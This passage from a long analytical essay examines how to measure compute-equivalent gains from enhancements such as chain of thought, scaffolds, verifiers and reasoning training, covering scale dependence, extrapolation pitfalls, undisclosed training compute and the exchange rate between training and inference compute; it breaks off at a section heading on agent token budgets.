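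HellaSwag has the highest CEG, yet chain of thought lowered the 175B model's score on it. If plain scores on this dataset rise with model size, the technique helped at 52B and hurt at 175B. If they fall, HellaSwag's CEG of 2 could be an artefact like the 0.05, because on a downward-sloping line a lower score corresponds to more training compute and so counts as a gain. Anyone who publishes a CEG from a fitted line should include the plain scores so that readers can tell these cases apart.

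The ranges 1.2 to 2 and 9 to 67 differ for several reasons, one of which is the type of task. Chain of thought helps most with problems that take several steps in sequence, such as arithmetic and letter puzzles, but most of the eight datasets behind the lower range test knowledge or reading. AQuA is the only mathematical one, and it gave no usable figure, so the lower range provides almost no evidence about mathematics.

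Another cause is that Google trained PaLM 540B on too little text for its size. The loss equation that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

Loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Here N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training PaLM 540B took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but according to the equation, a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about 7 × 10²³. PaLM 62B was much closer to the optimum, at 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP when 2.2 × 10²³ would have been enough. Using the compute-optimal figures reduces the compute ratio between the two models from about 9 to about 3. The 3 is approximate because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the equation to other models and other text, but undertraining seems to account for a good part of the disagreement.

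The other differences are harder to quantify. Davidson and colleagues had to assume that the 52B and 175B models were trained on the same number of tokens. The prompts also differed. The plain versions in the re-estimate were already chat assistants, trained further on human feedback, while PaLM had only been pretrained. Neither range is a general estimate of the gain from chain of thought.

### How the gain grows or shrinks with model size

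In experiments by Lanham and colleagues, models smaller than 13B gained little or nothing from chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues report that small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools. Whether such differences change the CEG depends on the slopes of the plain and enhanced curves.

Suppose that scores rise in straight lines with the logarithm of training compute C, measured in some convenient unit:

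Plain score = 20 + 10 × log₁₀ C

Enhanced score = 25 + 15 × log₁₀ C

At C = 1 the plain model scores 20 and the enhanced one 25. The plain model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so it needs 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times, as much compute to reach 25. At C = 10 the scores are 30 and 40, and the plain model needs 10 times as much. In general, the gap between the lines is 5 + 5 × log₁₀ C points, and dividing it by the plain slope of 10 gives

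log₁₀ CEG = 0.5 + 0.5 × log₁₀ C

The CEG is therefore √(10C), which roughly triples with every tenfold increase in compute. At C = 0.1 it is 1, and for smaller models the enhancement does harm. For any two straight lines, with intercept a and slope b for the plain models and a* and b* for the enhanced ones, the formula is

log₁₀ CEG = (a* − a)/b + (b*/b − 1) × log₁₀ C

The last term disappears only if the two lines have equal slopes, in which case the CEG is the same at every model size. Otherwise, the gain grows with compute if the enhanced line is steeper and shrinks if it is flatter.

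A growing gap in points isn't enough to show a growing CEG, because real curves bend near the floor and the ceiling of a benchmark. For example, if the plain curve is S-shaped from 0 to 100 with a steepness k of 2, an enhancement with a CEG of 5 at every size lifts a model from 5 points to about 18, from 50 to 80, and from 90 to 97. The enhancement is worth the same in compute to all three models, but someone looking only at points would conclude that it suits medium-sized models best. Similarly, the gain of only 0.8 points on ARC Easy, where the plain model already scored 96, doesn't necessarily mean that chain of thought was worth less there than on MMLU.

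Some enhancements help small models most. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tests looping, which means running some of a model's layers more than once, and compares each looped model with an unlooped counterpart. Only the smallest model improved, partly because it finished answers that would otherwise have used up the token budget. At 4B and 9B, none of the three post-training recipes changed accuracy significantly. One way of training the loop into a finished 4B model lowered its average score over several mathematics and science benchmarks from 60.3 to 51.0, though in only two training runs. A CEG measured on the smallest model would have been badly misleading for the 4B and 9B models.

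### Compute to catch up and compute saved

When the gain depends on size, the compute a plain model needs to catch up with the enhanced one differs from the compute the enhancement saves in matching the plain one. In the example above, the two factors at C = 10 are 10 and about 4.6, and they move further apart as compute grows:

| Compute C | Plain score | Enhanced score | Compute to catch up | Compute saved |
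|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 55 | 32 | 10 |

Both calculations start from the same gap in points. Catching up means climbing the plain line, so the gap is divided by the plain slope of 10. Saving compute means going back down the enhanced line, so the gap is divided by 15. The logarithms of the two factors therefore differ by the ratio of the slopes, and one factor can be converted into the other:

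Compute to catch up = (compute saved)^(b*/b)

With the numbers above, 4.6^1.5 is 10.

The factor of 10 appears twice in the table because both entries compare the same two models: an enhanced model with C = 10 and a plain model with C = 100, which both score 40. The two definitions differ only in which model counts as the base. The catch-up factor is measured from the enhanced model, and the saving is measured from the plain one.

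The difference can be large. On the equations that Ruan and colleagues fitted to GSM8K scores, chain of thought gives Llama 2 70B a catch-up factor of 71 but a saving of only about 10. For Llama 2 7B, the figures are 9.5 and 3.3. The catch-up factor is the right figure for estimating how good a finished model could become, while the saving is the right one for estimating how small a training run could reach a given capability.

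### Controlled experiments on pretraining methods

The best evidence that compute multipliers change with scale comes from pretraining experiments, where researchers can train both versions of a model at many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6M to 29M parameters and LSTMs, an older architecture, with up to 20.5M. They used the same web text and tokenizer for both, but searched for good learning rates separately for each architecture. They then fitted the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 as a power of compute, C. This excess loss fell as C^−0.093 for the transformers and as C^−0.067 for the LSTMs.

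A difference in scaling exponents, like a difference in slopes, makes the advantage change with compute, and the rate of change depends on which model's compute is the base. Gundlach and colleagues use the LSTM's compute, so the saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, and a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 1.9. With the transformer's compute as the base, the catch-up factor grows as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase.

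Extrapolating the curves beyond the measured advantages of 7.9 and 29 gives an advantage of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Such extrapolations are sensitive to the gap between the curves' exponents. A combined estimate for all the methods studied put the total gain at 3,360 for a 2023 budget, but changing the gap by a quarter in either direction moved the estimate to 485 or 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range.

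Not every method behaved like this. Transformers with the standard components of 2017 and transformers with modern ones had nearly the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), and the choice between two common training algorithms also made about the same difference at every scale. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend dividing compute between parameters and text differently than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. The gain from switching to the newer division shrinks at first as compute grows, then increases, reaching 3.7 at a 2023 budget. A researcher who tested only two sizes could find this gain constant, falling or rising, depending on the sizes chosen.

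*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares two model sizes directly. A group at the University of Chicago applied several changes to two GPT-2-style models, one with about 50M parameters and one with about 110M, training each for 50,000 steps. Epoch AI's newsletter presented the experiments in 2025.

| Change to the model | Multiplier at 50M | Multiplier at 110M |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
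| Multi-query attention (a memory-saving design) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster implementation) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The paper calls the changes in the last three rows "compute-independent", meaning that they help at every scale. They did help at both sizes, but the combined multiplier almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size, even though the improvement in loss grew from 0.14 to 0.26. The larger model was probably still improving quickly after 50,000 steps, so a given reduction in loss took fewer steps of training. Comparing the models after a fixed number of steps mixes the effect of model size with the effect of how far training has progressed.

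The multipliers for the two attention methods rise towards 1, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the values themselves are hard to interpret. When a method never reaches the baseline's final loss, the paper uses the method's own best loss as the target, so the multipliers in one column don't all refer to the same level of performance. At 110M, both attention methods also reached a lower best loss than the baseline. Under the paper's stated procedure, their multipliers should therefore be at least 1, but the reported values are 0.96 and 0.93, and the discrepancy is unexplained. The trend may still be real, and even stronger than reported.

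Josephson's (2025) newsletter article on this work, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the combined gain as about 3.5 and the model size as about 165M parameters. But the 3.5 is the result for the 50M model, and applying it to the larger model would overstate the gain by a factor of almost two.

### What carries over to post-training

These experiments support treating a CEG as a function of compute, with a separate value for each base model. They also show how to measure it, by training or testing both versions at several sizes, tuning each one properly, and comparing the slopes. Both points also apply to improvements that aren't architectures.

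These numbers do not apply to post-training enhancements. Gundlach and colleagues measured pretraining loss in small models and excluded reinforcement learning and scaffolds, and Josephson excludes fine-tuning, chain of thought and choosing among several answers. Loss also has no ceiling of 100 points, and its curves are far smoother than those of most benchmarks. An exponent fitted to loss therefore cannot be used to predict how the gain from a verifier on GSM8K will change between 7B and 70B.

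Even the direction of the trend is uncertain for post-training. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, finds no work that gives a clean relation between compute and gain for reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It does offer a reason to expect the gain to grow with scale. This kind of training rewards successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. Several studies also find that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, because a minimum success rate explains why an enhancement fails below some model size but not whether the gain keeps growing far above that size.

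Reinforcement learning would be difficult to test directly because it comes last, after choices about data and earlier training that can each affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on tasks unlike those it uses for training, and Forethought knows of no agreed public measure of that benefit. Prompts, tools and scaffolds are easier to study because a researcher can add them to existing models of several sizes without training anything.

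### Settling the choices in advance

Davidson and colleagues did not always report every task, only those they considered most representative of the real gain, which adds their own judgement to the inventors' choice of benchmarks. For future work they recommend controlled experiments on benchmarks specified beforehand, with one model family and compute-optimal training. Most of that advice costs little to follow:

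1. Fix the list of benchmarks before running anything. Include tasks close to the enhancement's purpose and at least one where it should make no difference, and leave out those on which the plain model is already near the floor or the ceiling. Plain scores should also rise with compute.
2. Report every benchmark separately, including those with no gain. An average CEG for Toolformer would fall with each translation test added to the list. Averaging also mixes lower bounds with point estimates.
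3. State the base model's parameters, training tokens and compute. If there are results at only one size, the figure applies to that size, and extending it to a larger model is a guess.
4. Say whether the figure is the compute needed to catch up or the compute saved, and print the plain and enhanced scores beside it.

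## What to do when no plain model reaches the enhanced score

The definition of a CEG assumes that a plain model would reach the enhanced score if its developer trained it with enough compute. Often no existing plain model has done so. C′ is then either an extrapolation or has no value at all, depending on the cause:

1. The enhanced score lies above the largest plain model's, but plain scores are still rising with compute.
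2. Plain scores hardly change with compute.
3. A plain model cannot attempt the task, however long its training.
4. No comparable plain model exists, or nobody outside the developer knows its training compute.

### Scores above the largest plain model

Extrapolation can fail badly, as the Minerva estimates show. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to PaLM's scores and used them to estimate the gains. Adding majority voting to fine-tuning raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, but from 1,700 to 1,200,000 on MATH.

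Voting probably looks so much more powerful on MATH because even the smallest Minerva outscored every plain PaLM model there, so the line had to be extended beyond the data. PaLM 540B used 67 times the compute of the 8B model. If the gains are measured from the 8B model, the estimate of 1,700 extends the line to 25 times the compute of PaLM 540B, and the estimate of 1,200,000 extends it to 18,000 times.

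The survey's summary table nevertheless gives the combined gain on the two hardest benchmarks as "> 2000". This makes an extrapolated estimate look like a lower bound, when the scores show only that the gain is above 67.

It helps to work out the training run that such a figure implies. PaLM 8B took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and 1,200,000 times that is 4.5 × 10²⁸. As a rule of thumb, the optimal number of tokens is twice the square root of the compute, so the run would need about 420 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many as Google used for PaLM. A run that large would face the shortage of text that Epoch AI warns about.

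The shape of the curve matters even more than the supply of text. Suppose three plain models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, score 2, 4 and 8 per cent, and an enhancement raises the smallest model's score to 20 per cent. If we plot score against the logarithm of compute, a straight line fits the three plain scores to within 0.7 points and gives a CEG of 1.3 million. An S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent fits them slightly better and gives 2,900. Ordinary noise in the scores would hide the difference between the fits. We can conclude only that the gain is above 100, assuming more compute would keep raising the plain score.

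The estimate for the LATS scaffold on HotpotQA, 10^(39/15) or about 400, has a similar weakness. If GPT-3.5 took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as Davidson and colleagues assume, a gain of 400 implies a training run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 40 times their figure for GPT-4. The estimate therefore extrapolates the line well beyond both of the points that define it.

The estimate also mixes two baselines. The 39-point gap is measured from the score with ReAct, an older scaffold, but the 15-point rise is between models without a scaffold. A consistent calculation would use the ReAct scores of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If GPT-4 scored 25 points higher with ReAct than GPT-3.5 did, for example, the CEG would be about 36.

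The safest option is to report only the bound from the best available pair of models, although very different gains can share the same bound.

A short extrapolation can be reasonable if plain scores are clearly rising and well away from the floor and ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores well at up to 6.7 times the compute of any model in their fit, but they had dozens of models trained by one method. For a fivefold extrapolation in compute, the test of predicting the largest plain model's score should use only plain models trained with less than a fifth of that model's compute. This requires plain models that span a wide range of compute, which are often unavailable.

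A third option is to measure the compute saved at a score that both plain and enhanced models reach. In the example with scores of 2, 4 and 8, a researcher could train a smaller model with 0.1 units of compute and add the enhancement. If it scored 7, the enhanced curve would reach 8 at about 0.12 units. The plain model needed 100 units to reach that score, so the saving is about 830-fold. This method requires no extrapolation, and training a smaller model takes far less compute than training a larger one.

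The saving measures something different from the catch-up factor, though, and it describes the enhancement's effect on a small model, which may be much weaker than its effect on a large one. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. In the example, the saving is 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reports of a saving measured on a small model should therefore include that model's training compute.

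### Flat baseline curves

A plain model may fall short of the enhanced score because extra compute barely helps on the benchmark. The CEG is then very large even if the enhancement is modest. On a straight-line fit, an enhancement that adds 5 points has these gains:

| Points plain models gain per tenfold increase in compute | CEG of a 5-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 |
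| 2 | 320 |
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 0 | undefined |
| −2 | 0.003 |

The improvement is the same in every row. When the slope is only a point or two, small errors in it change the CEG by orders of magnitude, and if the slope falls just below zero, an enormous gain appears as a loss.

MMLU has become a benchmark of this kind for strong models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. The newsletter puts the highest honest score at about 93 per cent, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. If the 1.5-point gain corresponded to a tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement that raised GPT-4.1's score to 93 per cent would have a CEG of about 74, even though it added fewer than three correct answers per hundred questions. An S-shaped curve with its ceiling at 93 per cent would give no finite CEG.

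The remedy depends on why the curve is flat. If scores are flat near the ceiling, a harder benchmark or a corrected set of questions may make them rise with compute again. If they are flat near the floor, they may start to rise with models larger than those tested, so a lower bound on the CEG is still worth reporting alongside the plain scores. If they are flat in the middle of the range, the benchmark measures something that pretraining compute doesn't improve, so CEG is the wrong measure for it.

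A lower bound on CEG can also be high because plain models barely improve with scale on the test. The survey gives WebGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a web browser, a CEG above 220 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Browsing, combined with choosing the best of several answers, improved the 760M model more than moving to the 175B model would have. But larger models can absorb more misconceptions from their training text. If plain scores on this test hardly rose between 760M and 175B, almost any improvement would beat the move to the larger model, and the 220 would mainly reflect the difference in size between the two models.

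Davidson and colleagues suspect that weak scaling explains some of the highest CEGs, and suggest using experiments to find such cases and correct or exclude them. One test compares the rise in plain scores across the whole model family with the standard error of that rise. If the rise is less than about three times its standard error, the slope is too uncertain to divide by, and the raw scores are more informative. A survey that excludes benchmarks for this reason should list them, because readers can't otherwise tell whether it left out failures or inflated successes.

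### Tasks a plain model cannot attempt

A language model without a scaffold only produces text. It can't search a computer's files, play Minecraft or operate a laboratory robot, and more pretraining would not give it access to them. One scaffold in the survey let GPT-4 look up chemical procedures and send instructions to a machine that handles liquids. No amount of training compute would let a plain model do this, so C′ doesn't exist. Calling the CEG "infinite" or "very large" would wrongly suggest that a plain model could reach the enhanced score with enough compute.

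Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for most of the scaffolds they reviewed. They also gave none for Tree of Thoughts, which searches through possible lines of reasoning, or for Parsel, which breaks a programming problem into small functions and solves them separately. Plain models can attempt the tasks in both cases, but the published data were insufficient to estimate a CEG. Parsel solved 25.5 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark, while the older systems AlphaCode and Codex solved no more than 14.5 per cent. That lead can't be converted into a CEG without scores for plain models at different amounts of compute.

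For agent tasks, a more useful baseline is a simple scaffold that runs the commands a model writes and returns the output. Every model can then attempt the task, and the curve can relate training compute to the score with this scaffold. The CEG of a more elaborate scaffold is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for a model with the simple scaffold to match its score. Both scaffolds should have the same tools, time limits and number of attempts, or the comparison will also include the effects of those differences.

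This leaves out the benefit of being able to act at all, which may be the largest part of what scaffolding provides. The result also depends on how simple the baseline is. A CEG of 4 over a basic command loop means something different from a CEG of 4 over a well-developed agent, so any report of the figure needs a full description of the baseline scaffold.

Researchers can also calculate the CEG using only tasks that a plain model can do. HumanEval is suitable because a model can write a short program without running it. On that benchmark, LATS with GPT-3.5 outscored plain GPT-4, which gives a CEG above 10. If 40 of the 100 tasks in a mixed benchmark need no tools, researchers can calculate the CEG on those 40 and separately report how many of the other tasks the agent solved.

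Researchers must choose the subset by what the tasks require, not by which ones a plain model solved. Some past successes were lucky, so selecting them inflates the plain score unless the researchers test the models again afterwards. Even a well-chosen subset will usually understate a scaffold's value, because it leaves out the tasks the scaffold was built for. If few tasks remain, it is better to report the two success rates, the cost and the task list without a CEG, or to use one of the substitutes for a CEG.

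### Missing base models and undisclosed compute

Most of the models in the 2023 survey had published parameter and training-token counts, often for several sizes. An outsider repeating the measurement on a frontier model today usually lacks both the plain model, which developers seldom release, and a figure for its training compute. The pretrained models that developers do release may already have been trained on instructions and worked reasoning. If that data accounted for a factor of 3 in a total gain of 10, adding reasoning training would appear to give a gain of only about 3.3.

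Switching off a model's extended thinking doesn't recover the plain model, since the reasoning training remains. It can also be unclear whether two models share a base. The pretraining losses that developers have recently published are nearly identical for GPT-4o and o1, and for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which supports Epoch AI's pairing of these models. But in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov infers that both OpenAI and Anthropic now probably continue pretraining existing models. If so, a newer release may differ from its predecessor in both pretraining and post-training, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

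In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure has a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other developers still keep their figures secret.

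Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He now thinks some of them are below 10²⁶, which would make his guess at least three times too high. He also points out that "most" leaves room for models above the limit. Other public estimates are higher. Days before Kaplan's statement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models in general at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

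Training compute is hard for outsiders to estimate, partly because they may have to guess the number format. They may start from the number of chips and the length of the run, but a chip performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. A wrong guess about the format alone can put the estimate off by a factor of two to four.

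The effect of a threefold error on a CEG depends on where the error enters the calculation:

| Compute figure that is three times too high | Reported CEG | Corrected CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Every model's | 10 | 10 |
| The base model's, used only as the denominator | 10 | 30 |
| The larger plain model's, in a pair comparison | above 10 | above 3.3 |
| The larger plain model's, on a line through two models, with an 8-point gain and a 20-point rise between them | 8 | 5 |
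| The larger plain model's, on a line through two models, with a 39-point gain and a 15-point rise between them | 400 | 23 |

The last two rows follow from one formula. If the larger plain model used R times as much compute as the smaller and scored r points more, an enhancement that adds g points to the smaller has a CEG of R^(g/r). A threefold error in R therefore changes the CEG by a factor of 3^(g/r). This factor is less than three for interpolation, because g is smaller than r, but more than three for extrapolation, reaching 17 in the case of LATS.

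No plain OpenAI model reaches o3's score, and the training compute is undisclosed. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-4.5 is a large model without reasoning training. If it used R times as much compute as GPT-4o, o3's gain over GPT-4o is more than R, and extending a straight line of score against log compute through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gives a gain of R^2.2. That is about 14 if R is 3.3, 160 if R is 10 and 1,800 if R is 30. OpenAI hasn't published R, so none of these figures is reliable enough to quote as an estimate.

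Kaplan's ceiling, as an upper limit on the base model's compute, gives a lower limit on the CEG only if C′ is known from elsewhere. If we know only that two models each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the ratio of their compute could be anything. According to backslashN, the ceiling also covers post-training, but the denominator of a CEG should include only the base model's pretraining.

Kaplan's explanation also strengthens the objection that curves drawn through successive frontier models combine the effects of better methods and more compute. More accurate compute figures would not separate these effects, so the baseline has to come from models trained by the same method at about the same time.

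### Open families that allow a clean test

A few open families still meet those conditions. OLMo 2 is a good candidate because its developers publish the training data and partly trained versions of the models. A researcher can search the data for benchmark questions and worked solutions, and choose a version saved before any late training stage that adds instructions or mathematics. Delphi is smaller, but it also suits a baseline curve because it uses a single data recipe.

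The range of sizes in such a family determines how large a gain it can measure without extrapolation. The 13B OLMo 2 model that Bhagia and colleagues used as a target took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The 1.3B model in their ladder, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the family could measure a gain of up to nearly 2,000-fold for an enhanced 1.3B model. For an enhanced 7B model, the limit is only about 2.3-fold, because the plain 7B model already took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

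CEG can therefore be measured over the widest range for the weakest models. That suits prompts, verifiers and fine-tuning on tasks that a small model can sometimes do, but a 1.3B model is unlikely to make much use of an elaborate agent scaffold. If an enhancement needs a 7B model, a CEG above 2.3 can only be given as a bound unless someone trains a larger plain model on the same data. The 13B model was also trained on far more text than is optimal, so even that bound needs a correction, or a baseline curve with separate terms for parameters and tokens.

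## Accounting for extra inference compute

Enhancements with similar compute-equivalent gains can need very different amounts of inference compute. In the 2023 survey, Toolformer's gain was above 20 with no extra inference compute, while the GSM8K verifier's was above 26 with about 200 times as much compute per problem. The verifier let a 6B model outscore a 175B model, which uses about 29 times as much compute per token as the 6B model alone. The 6B model and its verifier therefore use about seven times as much inference compute per problem as the 175B model. They take much less compute to train, but over enough problems the 175B model uses less compute in total.

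### The exchange rate between training and inference

The trade can be plotted with inference compute per answer on the horizontal axis and training compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Combinations that give the same score form a line, which slopes downwards because a model with less training compute needs more inference compute to do equally well. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses such lines to represent a constant level of capability.

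The exchange rate is the steepness of the line, or how many tenfold cuts in training compute a tenfold increase in inference compute offsets. At a rate of 1, ten times the inference compute offsets a tenfold cut in training compute, while at a rate of 0.5 it offsets only about a threefold cut.

A CEG gives two points on such a line, one for the enhanced model and one for the larger plain model that matches it. Suppose the gain is g, the enhancement multiplies inference compute by k, and the larger plain model costs s times as much per answer as the smaller plain one. The two systems then differ by a factor of g in training and k/s in inference, so

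exchange rate = log g / log(k/s)

For the verifier, g and s are both about 29 and k is about 200, which gives a rate of about 1.7. If k is smaller than s, the enhanced model takes less compute both to train and to run, so there is no tradeoff between training and inference compute. Studies that count tokens instead of operations in effect set s to 1. This overstates the compute used by extra inference, because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

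### Measurements from 2021 to 2024

The older measurements concern game-playing programs and language models that have since been surpassed, but their designs are still useful. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations, and the size of that tree can be changed after training. Jones tested players on a 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions and rated them by their results against one another.

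Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in test-time compute at the same playing strength, until the search shrank to a single position. The exchange rate was about 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute for each order of magnitude of test-time compute. Jones had expected that gaining strength would take much less compute at test time than in training. He suggests that test-time compute can substitute for training so easily because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

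Villalobos and Atkinson extended these experiments in their 2023 report for Epoch AI and found that the rate depends on the player's strength. A 40-fold increase in inference replaced a tenfold increase in training among weak players, while among strong players a 13-fold increase in inference was enough to replace a 40-fold increase in training. At perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, because a bigger network could not play perfectly without a bigger search.

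Their results for other techniques show how far each trade can go:

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold | Inference |
| Pruning (removing the least important connections) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | Inference |
| Tree search in Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold | Either |
| Many samples, few of which can be checked | 10-fold | 28-fold | Training |
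| Many samples, all of which can be checked cheaply | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | Training |

The last row is the least reliable because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated a curve to twice the range of their data, and on an easier mathematics benchmark further samples stopped helping. They gave no range for chain of thought because a model usually either uses it or doesn't, so there is no curve to fit. They expected combinations of techniques to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless checking answers takes little compute.

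AlphaCode is the best-known example of improving performance by taking more samples. Davidson and colleagues found that the 300M model with a million samples per problem outscored the 9B model with 1,000. Training took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP for the 9B model (6 × 8.7 billion parameters × 1,250 billion tokens) and 6.0 × 10²⁰ for the 300M model, so taking 1,000 times as many samples had a CEG above 100. The 9B model uses about 31 times as much compute per token. If the programs are equally long, the 300M model therefore used about 33 times as much compute per problem, which gives an exchange rate of about 1.3.

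Villalobos and Atkinson got a rate of about 0.7 from the same system. They fitted curves to all the model sizes, whereas Davidson and colleagues used one pair, which probably made their estimate too high. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that with 1,000 samples, the 9B and 41B models both solved 16.9 per cent of the validation problems. Extra training improved performance very little at that number of samples, and this inflates the CEG. With a million samples, the 9B model solved 30.1 per cent and the 41B model 31.8. DeepMind also found that larger models generally gained more from each tenfold increase in samples, so a rate measured between two sizes may not hold for others.

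### Matching the total compute

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fixed total of training and inference compute is better used to train a larger model or to give a smaller one more inference compute. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. The larger model gave one answer to each of 500 MATH problems, while the smaller one could revise its answers or search for a solution with the help of a verifier.

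A model with M times as many parameters costs M times as much to train and to run. The smaller model is cheaper to train, and Snell and colleagues let it spend the difference on its answers. If D_train is the number of training tokens and D_answer the number of answer tokens over the model's lifetime, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3 × (D_train / D_answer) × (M − 1)

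The 3 appears because a training token takes 6 operations per parameter and an answer token takes 2. With M at 14, the allowance depends heavily on how much people will use the model:

| Answer tokens per training token | Inference multiplier for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Extra inference compute generally improved results more than using a larger model did on easy and intermediate problems, or when the model had few answers to write. The larger model generally did better on the hardest problems and under heavy use.

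Several choices favoured the smaller model. The budget left out the compute for judging difficulty, and the larger model got only one attempt. The larger model also had more parameters but was trained on no more text, which is not the best use of extra training compute. The method of comparison is sound, but the results probably overstate how often extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training.

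### Reasoning models

By 2025, small models could use inference compute far more effectively. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, with a well-chosen search method, outscored Llama 3.1 405B, which has 135 times as many parameters, on two mathematics benchmarks. For such pairs, the paper estimates that the smaller model uses 100 to 1,000 times less total compute. Both benchmarks have short answers that are easy to mark, and the larger model used only chain of thought. The two models also come from different releases, so their size ratio can't be read directly as a CEG.

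Reasoning training teaches a model to write long answers, so the inference multiplier is part of the enhancement. Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning models was a gain of around 10, split about evenly on a logarithmic scale between the training and the longer thinking. The split is less even in the same data when the training's effect is measured in points at equal answer length. On MATH level 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 6 points more than its presumed base model at the same length, and a further 28 with answers up to 30 times as long. The figures were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 on the mock AIME. The second figure in each pair is also partly due to the training, which taught the model to make use of so many tokens.

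A gain of 10 at 30 times the inference compute corresponds to an exchange rate of about 1, if the plain model that matches it is compute-optimal and so uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. This is at the top of the range given by the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he writes that 10 times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Ord takes that range from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so his essay is not independent evidence.

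Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated the exchange rate from newer public models. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two counts differ by a factor of only 14. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore replaces about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute by the stated figure, or about 0.9 by the counts.

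Both rates treat every token as taking the same amount of compute. If the models with less training are also about a third of the size, 14 times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as much compute, and the rate rises to about 1.5. The comparison also averages the best models from many families, so newer training methods may account for part of the difference.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are a cleaner comparison, because they came out on the same day and the larger had about nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. So even within one model family, the exchange rate between inference and training compute depends on the task.

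### Token budgets for agents

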